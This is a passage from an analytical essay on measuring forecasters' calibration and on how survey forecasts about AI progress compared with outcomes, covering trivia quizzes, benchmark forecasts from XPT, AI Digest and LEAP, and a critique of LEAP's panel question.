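In 2014 the organisers used ten questions, which *2014 Survey Results* lists with their answers. They included the largest bone in the body, the state where Barack Obama was born, the planet with the highest density and the best-selling computer game. For 1,141 complete sets of answers, one reader added up each person's ten probabilities to find how many questions they expected to get right. On average, people expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40. They were therefore overconfident by about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 on the question about Bayes.

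Even this small gap depended on how strictly the reader marked the quiz. Accepting misspelled answers such as "Mitochondira" gave the average person another 0.15 correct answers. Rejecting them would have raised the overconfidence from 0.39 questions to 0.54, with more than a quarter of that due to spelling. A few people also misread the form. One typed probabilities into the answer boxes, and so gave "100" as the place where the Battle of Trafalgar was fought, with 100% confidence. Others seem to have written 0.99 when they meant 99%, which makes someone who knows nearly all the answers look like the worst forecaster in the sample. Multiple-choice answers and a slider for the probability would prevent all of these errors.

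Numerical questions need a sensible margin too. A recent LessWrong survey asked for a date and counted any guess within 10% as correct. That margin is reasonable for a weight, but for the year of the American Declaration of Independence it would accept anything from 1599 to 1953. The organisers should allow a margin of a fixed number of years instead.

### Easy questions, hard questions

*2014 Survey Results* describes readers as badly underconfident on all the easy questions and badly overconfident on all the hard ones. For example, 87% knew which Norse god was called the All-Father, but readers on average gave their answers a 75% chance of being right. Only 18% knew the densest planet, but the average stated chance of being right was 35%. Psychologists have found this *hard–easy effect* in many experiments.

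People look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones partly because analysts sort the questions after seeing the results. Imagine that Ruth gives herself a 60% chance on each of ten questions and is right about six, so her calibration is perfect. An analyst calls the six she got right "easy" and the four she got wrong "hard". Ruth was 60% sure of her answers in both groups, so she looks underconfident on the easy questions, which she always got right, and overconfident on the hard ones, which she always got wrong. Sorting by how many other people were right has a weaker version of the same flaw, because Ruth can't know in advance which questions most people will get wrong.

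The choice of questions can produce overconfidence in a similar way. Quiz writers like surprising facts, and people who reason sensibly from what they know do badly on a quiz full of them. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting gave German students ordinary general-knowledge questions and also asked them which of two randomly drawn German cities had more inhabitants. The students were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions, but not on the city questions. An organiser who wants to measure people's calibration should therefore draw the questions at random from a large, defined pool.

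### Ranges that should contain the truth

Overconfidence is harder to explain away when people give ranges. For each question, respondents give a low and a high number and are meant to be 90% sure that the truth lies between them. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the truth on about nine out of ten questions. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Don Moore and Paul Healy, 2008) cites several experiments in which 90% ranges contained the truth less than half the time.

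A respondent who knows how the marking works can cheat by giving nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one. To prevent this, an analyst can use a score that penalises width as well as misses. For a 90% range, the standard penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range. LessWrong's 2023 survey had a question about the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity, which is 185 kg. An answer of "100 to 300" would get a penalty of 200. An answer of "200 to 250" would get 50 for the width and 20 × 15 = 300 for the miss, or 350 in total.

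Ranges are also closer to what AI surveys collect. Ruth's 10% and 90% dates, 2032 and 2085, are the ends of an 80% range. If she is like most people in these experiments, that range is too narrow, even though it covers 53 years.

### What self-ratings predict

Moore and Healy argue that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. *Overplacement* is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. *Overprecision* is being too sure that your answer is right, for example by giving a range that is too narrow. Asking people to predict their score can reveal overestimation, and asking them to predict their rank can reveal overplacement, but a person may show one without the other.

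Moore and Healy gave people a long series of trivia quizzes of varying difficulty. After hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. After easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so they guess close to the scores they would usually expect.

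Suppose the usual score on a quiz is 5 out of 10, and Ruth takes a hard one on which everyone gets 2. She notices that it is hard and guesses that she got 3. She knows less about how the others did, so she stays closer to the usual score and guesses that they got 4. She has overestimated her own score by a point but still ranks herself below average. If everyone gets 8 on an easy quiz, the same reasoning leads her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others.

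This matters for AI surveys because forecasting the next 75 years is extremely hard. If the pattern carries over, researchers asked to rank themselves as forecasters will put themselves below their colleagues. Readers may take this for modesty about their forecasts, but the researchers could still be far too confident in the dates and probabilities they give.

Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), covering skills from sport to academic work, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance. If scores are bell-shaped, a correlation of that size means that about 59 of every 100 people who rate themselves in the top half are in it, compared with 50 if self-ratings were unrelated to performance. The correlation was higher for specific abilities than for broad ones, and for tasks that were familiar,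 simple and objectively scored. Judging one's own calibration about distant technology meets none of these conditions.

Studies of people who estimate for a living aren't more encouraging. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues had experts predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then gave them the questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. The LessWrong results concern markers of skill rather than self-ratings. In 2014, calibration scores didn't correlate with IQ, test scores or standing on the forum.

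So there is little reason to give extra weight to respondents who call themselves well calibrated. Self-ratings still help describe the sample. Readers of the survey would want to know, for example, if most of the researchers who gave a 5% risk of extinction also said they didn't trust their own small percentages.

### How many questions it takes

Ruth was right about six of the ten statements she gave 80%. Ten statements are too few to show that she is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated person would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. The standard error of the share that come true is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10), or 12.6 percentage points, so 95% of such results will fall within about 25 points of the true share. The test therefore can't show whether 70% of such statements come true, as Ruth claims, or 50% or 80%.

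Luck also inflates the miscalibration part of the Brier score, because any chance departure from the diagonal counts as an error. A perfectly calibrated person who gave the same 20 answers as Ruth would have a miscalibration of 0.0185 on average. Ruth's was 0.020, so she may be perfectly calibrated.

Narrowing the margin of error at 80% to 10 points takes 62 answers, and narrowing it to 5 points takes 246. Few people will answer that many questions in a survey about AI. A short quiz can still detect large calibration errors. Someone with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges has only about a 1% chance of capturing six or fewer of ten correct answers, and many people do worse than that.

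Calibration takes the most questions to check when probabilities are small, and small probabilities matter most in surveys about human survival. Suppose Olga gives a 0.1% chance to each of a long list of unrelated disasters, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 1%. If the critic is right, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* cases is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below the usual 5% standard at 299 cases. Olga would therefore need about 300 forecasts in a row with no disaster to rule out the critic's figure. Even if her 0.1% is exactly right, there is a 26% chance of at least one disaster in those 300 cases, and then she could not rule it out.

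The Brier score barely distinguishes an answer of 0.1% from an answer of 1%. When the disaster doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.000001 and 0.0001. If the true rate is 1%, answering 0.1% adds an expected penalty of only 0.00008 per question, which is too small to detect amid ordinary variation. Log loss separates the two answers more sharply when a disaster does occur, but this still requires waiting for one.

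### From trivia to the year 2100

Even a long, well-made quiz measures calibration only on its own questions. The result is useful for judging Ruth's expectations for 2045 only to the extent that the skill carries over to them.

Calibration learned on trivia may carry over to other subjects. Part of calibration is learning to put a number on how sure you feel, and people who discover that they are right only six times in ten when they feel "90% sure" can adjust on any subject. Forecasters have also shown good calibration outside trivia. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore et al., 2017) followed thousands of people who predicted hundreds of world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and training reduced the gap.

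Those events had outcomes within months, however, and the organisers picked them to be neither too easy nor too hard. According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, the question writers aimed for events with a likelihood between 10% and 90%. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the research that identified superforecasters. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors had called that research a masquerade that claimed to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues reply that their goal was to help intelligence analysts judge the probability of near-term events, not to assess extreme risks. They report average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, scientific competitors and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. But they concede that nobody has tested whether their methods of choosing and training forecasters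 work for extreme risks. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and don't know how quickly. Finding out who is well calibrated about such risks might take centuries.

They answer that policy has to rest on some judgement of probability anyway, and that pretending otherwise favours whoever tells the most frightening story. That is a good reason to keep asking for the numbers, but it doesn't show that a superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction caused by AI is better calibrated than an expert's 3%, since neither group has a record of forecasting events that rare.

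People also reach their answers differently on quizzes and long-run forecasts. On a trivia question, Ruth can consult her memory, and a feeling of familiarity is some guide to whether she is right. To forecast 2045, she has to imagine how research will go, and how easily she can picture a story may have little to do with how likely it is. Her forecasts can also all be wrong for the same reason. If AI progress turns out much faster than she expects, her dates for truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers will all be too late, so 50 such forecasts are a much weaker test of her calibration than 50 independent questions.

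Quizzes drawn from the respondents' own field are a partial remedy. In structured expert judgement, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for problems such as nuclear safety, experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017, and in most of them the weighted forecasts beat a simple average on questions held back from the weighting. This shows that skill on some questions carries over to others in the same field. The held-back questions also had known answers, so whether skill carries over to forecasts about the end of the century remains untested. For AI surveys, the nearest equivalent would be forecasts about AI that can be checked within a year or two.

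### A model test

The following items are for a 2027 survey of at least 1,000 people. They come after the questions about AI so that doing badly on them can't shake anyone's confidence before they give their forecasts.

> You will see 20 pairs of countries. For each pair, choose the country you think has more people, and say how sure you are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). Please don't look anything up. You have 20 seconds for each pair. Next, for ten facts about computing, give a low and a high number so that you are 90% sure the true figure lies between them. Without going back, how many of the 20 pairs do you think you got right? How many of your ten ranges do you think contain the true figure? Out of 100 people taking this survey, how many do you think did better than you on the pairs?

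The software draws each respondent's pairs at random from all countries with more than a million people. This keeps surprising facts from dominating the quiz and prevents one misleading pair from affecting the whole sample, as Tokyo's stations did. The time limit makes it harder to use a search engine or a chatbot. The facts about computing, such as the number of transistors on a named chip, bring the test closer to the respondents' subject, and the organisers should draw these at random too.

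With 20 pairs, each person's share of correct answers has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the organisers shouldn't tell Ruth that she is overconfident or weight her forecasts by the result. If 1,000 people take part, their 20,000 answers would reduce the margin to less than a point if all the answers were independent. The actual margin is somewhat larger because one person's answers resemble each other, but the sample is still large enough to produce a good calibration curve. It is also large enough to test whether self-ratings mean anything in this sample, by comparing the quarter of respondents who predicted the highest scores with the quarter who predicted the lowest.

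Suppose the top quarter expect to get 17 pairs right and get 15, while the bottom quarter expect 11 and get 14. The group that expected to do better would have done so, but by one pair instead of six. The organisers could then print the two groups' median dates for AI side by side. If the dates were ten years apart, readers would know that the more confident group had scored only slightly higher, and on questions about the populations of countries rather than AI.

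## How past survey forecasts about AI compare with what happened

Some forecasts about AI have now come due, and they show how well people predict AI more directly than questions about the populations of countries do. Researchers have scored two large sets of these forecasts. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, badly underestimated AI progress over the next three years. People who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, came close on several of the results they forecast for 2025.

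### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the XPT's 169 participants did. The table shows the probabilities they gave between June and October 2022 for four AI results that later occurred. The first three are scores on *benchmarks*, standard tests for AI systems.

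| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

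Both groups thought each of these results unlikely, and the superforecasters gave them less than half the probability that the experts did. The experts were therefore more accurate about AI, but the superforecasters were more accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields, the experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did.

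Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good overall score in the XPT therefore mostly reflects not expecting too much change, which was a mistake on the AI questions.

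### The survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped to score the answers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

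Respondents saw the latest value for each quantity and forecast its value at the end of 2025. They could also add an 80% range.

| Quantity | Value shown | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
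| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI first called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, when the outcome was listed as 66.3%. The listed outcome has since changed, and the forecast now looks worse. Epoch AI's figure for the ranges may still use the older outcome.

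Respondents' forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, partly because the organisers told them the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting score gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Many respondents also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

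An outdated baseline also made the revenue forecast less accurate. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on a figure from August 2024, and by December the true rate was about $6.4 billion. Respondents, who expected AI to transform the world within a few years, predicted that revenue would multiply by 3.4 and underestimated it by almost half. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

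Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80% and far better than in the trivia experiments. But fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a valid range. The ranges also concern only seven outcomes, so one more surprise like the revenue figure would have noticeably lowered the share that contained the outcome.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise to "high". In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues announced that this question would have no clear answer. Epoch AI later scored the question as a yes. Organisers who tie a question to a company's scale should say in advance how they will score it if the company changes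 the scale.

### Why the records differ

A 9% probability for a result that occurred can't be compared directly with a median forecast that was 20 points too low, because they are different measures. The difference in performance is still probably real, and much of it comes from timing. The XPT ended a month before the release of ChatGPT and asked about results up to three years away, while the AI Digest's respondents forecast only one year ahead.

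In the AI Digest survey, forecasts for FrontierMath rose sharply within a few weeks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The combined forecast of 40% was very accurate, but it mixes these early answers, which were much too low, with later ones that were slightly too high.

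Forecasts of the mathematical olympiad improved in the same way. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened in August 2024, and its 21 forecasters gave a median date of December 2025. The question was about a large language model (LLM) that anyone can use, whereas the models that reached gold standard in July 2025 were experimental. Still, these forecasters placed a similar event within months of July 2025, while the XPT's superforecasters, who had seen two fewer years of progress, had given a 2.3% chance of gold by then.

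The type of respondent seems to matter less. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it after 2030. The second group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. This isn't a strong test, because 90% of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey included few real sceptics.

XPT participants also underestimated growth in spending on training, which helps drive AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.4, while growth of 91% multiplies it by 7. Anyone who expected the slower growth would naturally have expected lower scores on every benchmark.

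### Forecasts now due or overtaken

In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast AI models' 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed four times in five on software tasks that take an expert three hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

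On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'. In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a rate that would close the 18-minute gap in about two weeks.

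The report's latest figure, from November, is a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Converting this to an 80% horizon is risky. In early spring, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. The same ratio would give an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours in November, matching the experts' forecast. But if the May figure had doubled every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would have been over 10 hours by then. LEAP's end-of-year forecast could therefore prove very accurate or far too low, depending partly on which tasks the organisers use to judge the forecast. Its longer-term forecast looks too low on either estimate. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, but even starting from 3.4 hours, the current trend would reach eight in spring 2027.

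The measurements are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If that applies to the 80% figure for Mythos, the figure rises to at least 3 hours and 58 minutes, which would mean the experts' forecast for December was already too low in May. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a question about it would be easier to score fairly than one about the horizon on a particular date.

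Such a forecast can be declared wrong too soon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours in February, though that measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's November figure was 27 hours, far closer to her original forecast, although the new tasks are harder, so this isn't a clean comparison.

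AI has reached some milestones about two decades earlier than ESPAI's forecasts. In 2023, the researchers' pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, and of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal by 2045. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, meets both descriptions, since it solves a Millennium Prize problem and any top journal would want it. In 2025, LEAP's experts thought it more likely than not that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The 2026 proof is consistent with that forecast, although it came early in the period.

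ESPAI's respondents did better on nearer milestones. Two of these were AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Their pooled forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do each of these by 2028. Cotra reports that by early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, both much larger projects than a payment site. Fine-tuning a language model is one of the tasks in RE-Bench, and AI had passed the expert standard on that benchmark overall by the end of 2025. It isn't surprising for a milestone to arrive two or three years before its 50% date, because the forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then.

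### What a surprise can show

The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, but the result doesn't show that they were poorly calibrated. Events that well-calibrated people give a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and this was a single event. The result also depended on luck. The AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. If the paper had included two hard problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

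Three other surprises in the XPT may strengthen the case less than they seem to, because the four AI results weren't independent. Larger and better-trained language models raised scores on all the tests, so someone who misjudged that trend would be wrong four times. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' would give 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If the results always came together, their joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

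ESPAI's two mathematical forecasts are a clearer case, since a single proof overtook both. They also have a selection problem, because ESPAI asked about 39 tasks in 2023, and anyone who looks up a forecast because the event has just happened will mostly find forecasts that were too late. For a fair check, the organisers could add up the probabilities respondents gave that AI would be able to do each of the 39 tasks by a certain year, then compare the total with the number AI can do by then. If the probabilities for 2028 add up to 20 and AI can do 30 of the tasks, the forecasts were too cautious overall, though one trend could still explain much of the gap.

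Metaculus has published a broader check, covering all the AI forecasts on its platform. It reports a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, modestly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. The forecasters did better on questions about quantities.

Repeated errors in one direction are stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single error, provided each forecast was made after the previous outcome was known. Suppose Ruth forecasts a benchmark score every January and learns the result every December. If her first forecast is too low because progress is faster than she thought, she can allow for that in the next one. If she is well calibrated, her median should then be too low about as often as too high, even if the same trend drives progress every year, and the chance of six forecasts in a row being too low would be 1 in 64. Six forecasts made on the same day for different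 benchmarks might all be too low for the same reason, so they would be much weaker evidence.

No survey group has yet produced such a long series of scored forecasts about AI, but different groups have underestimated progress. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it could do so by 2023. The XPT's participants made forecasts in 2022 that were too low, and the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023 gave dates for mathematics that were much too late. Since each group could have learned from earlier surprises, this suggests that people who forecast AI several years ahead don't adjust enough. The AI Digest survey complicates the pattern, because its respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on two other benchmarks. A survey designer would do better to ask the same people every year and show them how their last forecasts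 turned out than to simply move all the dates in a new survey earlier.

### From short-run accuracy to the year 2100

The XPT's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose forecasts about extinction to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

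Forecasting skill and beliefs about extinction could still be related. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If lasting skill explained only a fifth of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about extinction would appear as about 0.13, too small to detect. The questions also covered topics from bioweapons to solar power, so a person's total score is a poor measure of how well they understand AI.

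A reader might prefer to use only the AI questions, on which the experts did better. The median expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Trusting both groups equally gives an average of 1.7%. If the benchmark results favour the experts by 3 to 1, weighting the forecasts by that ratio gives 2.3%. Even the inflated ratio of 65 to 1 gives only 3.0%. The near-term record therefore changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, even assuming that whoever forecasts benchmarks better also forecasts extinction better.

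That assumption is doubtful because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is how closely benchmark scores track progress towards machines that can do everything. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about this. The risk of extinction also depends on things that no benchmark measures, such as whether people could correct a dangerous system in time.

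Direct evidence about very long forecasts is rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for borders, where expertise had given no advantage over shorter ones. A short-run record can therefore be of some use in judging 25-year forecasts, at least within one subject. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that were uncommon but not extremely rare, and they acknowledge small samples and a hurried procedure. Their findings may not apply to forecasts of human extinction by 2100, which concern an event that has never happened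 and a period three times as long.

Good short-run forecasters can also be wrong about a century if they forget that risk accumulates. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63% chance over 100 years, if the years are independent. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on yearly forecasts and still mistakenly give 1% for the whole century.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute can then repeat its comparison using forecasts made up to eight years ahead, though that is still a tenth of the time to 2100.

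## Asking people to predict what others will say

People take more care over a forecast when something depends on it, but organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts about that year, and they could never reward a correct forecast of human extinction. Tetlock and co-authors (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgements.

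Some outcomes are hard to score even when they are only a few years away. Experts may still disagree in 2031, for example, about whether "rapid AI progress by 2030" happened. To deal with this, organisers can let a panel decide what happened, pay forecasters for predicting each other's answers, or pay people whose opinions prove more common than other people predicted.

### Letting a panel decide

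In a *panel-settled question*, respondents forecast what a particular group will say on a particular date. The organisers then survey the group on that date and score each forecast against the result with an ordinary scoring rule. The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists is an extreme case because the panel is one person.

LEAP's organisers prefer to settle questions with public data. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they will settle a question about self-driving taxis from companies' reports, or consult at least three outside experts if there are none. For some other quantities without data, the panellists themselves will estimate the true value when the question comes due. The organisers don't plan to score the question about the Technological Richter Scale, because they consider it inherently subjective. Instead, they offered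 ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons.

Paying people to forecast a panel's verdict works only if the panel still exists when the verdict is due, its members answer honestly, and they understand the question's wording as the respondents did. It also gives forecasters a reason to predict the panel's mistakes. A forecaster who thinks experts will keep raising their standard for AGI should, to win the prize, predict that the panel will say AGI doesn't exist, even if she expects machines to meet today's definition. A panel helps with vague outcomes, but distant ones remain a problem because nobody can collect a prize until the panel votes.

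### LEAP's 23%

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, panellists read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the *moderate* scenario, it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days, and in the *rapid* scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. The scenarios also cover research, novels, songs and robots.

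The average expert's answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. When the Forecasting Research Institute published them in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, and used this as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Ten days later, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that nobody had given a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compares the answers to a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. By 2 December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

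*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), shows that the probability people give an outcome can be very different from the probability they give a majority of choosing it. A panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance and mostly trust the panel. She thinks the majority has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her chance of a "rapid" majority is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

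LEAP asked for a share of members, which requires a different calculation. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to say "rapid" if progress will be rapid and 13 if it won't. Her best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which LEAP's organisers use for single-number answers, it is the mean of what she expects, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members. Under absolute error, it is the median, which is 13 members because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid. The blog post gives 20 and 11 members because of arithmetic errors.

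| What the panellist has to give | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| Chance that most members say "rapid" | 36% |
| Share who say "rapid", under squared error | 37% |
| Share who say "rapid", under absolute error | 23% |

The top and bottom rows match by coincidence. If she raised her estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 45%, her best answer under absolute-error scoring would still be 13 members, but at 51% it would be 49.

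Readers can't convert the published average back into a belief, either. If this panellist had answered 23% under squared error, with the same expectations about her colleagues, she would have to believe that the chance of rapid progress was only 0.3%. If she had expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same answer would mean she believed the chance was 23%. The institute's original wording was therefore right only for people who had that expectation and answered with squared error in mind. The expectation would be reasonable for Bouchard's example of a volcano, because nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether it has erupted, but it is much less reasonable when the panel must choose between three long descriptions of AI.

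Few panellists are likely to have done these sums. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what people had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted that he thought he was estimating the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. Others probably gave their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore likely to be an average of answers to at least three different questions, and correcting the report can't separate them.

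Even people who read the question correctly had to guess who would be voting. The instructions described a panel of 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the experts who had completed at least one of the first three waves, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists.

### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. Besides the software jobs, it includes songs as good as a major record label's and robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, although that question set more detailed conditions. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate still had to choose the slow scenario. Calling it slow may also have anchored respondents by making a large advance look like the least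 that could happen.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that "best match" covers anything short of the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. His team had tested a version that described current abilities, but a longer question tires respondents and introduces other errors. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that respondents can't have thought the slow scenario was hard to reach, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that people could have cited a figure of 95% as evidence against an anchor too.

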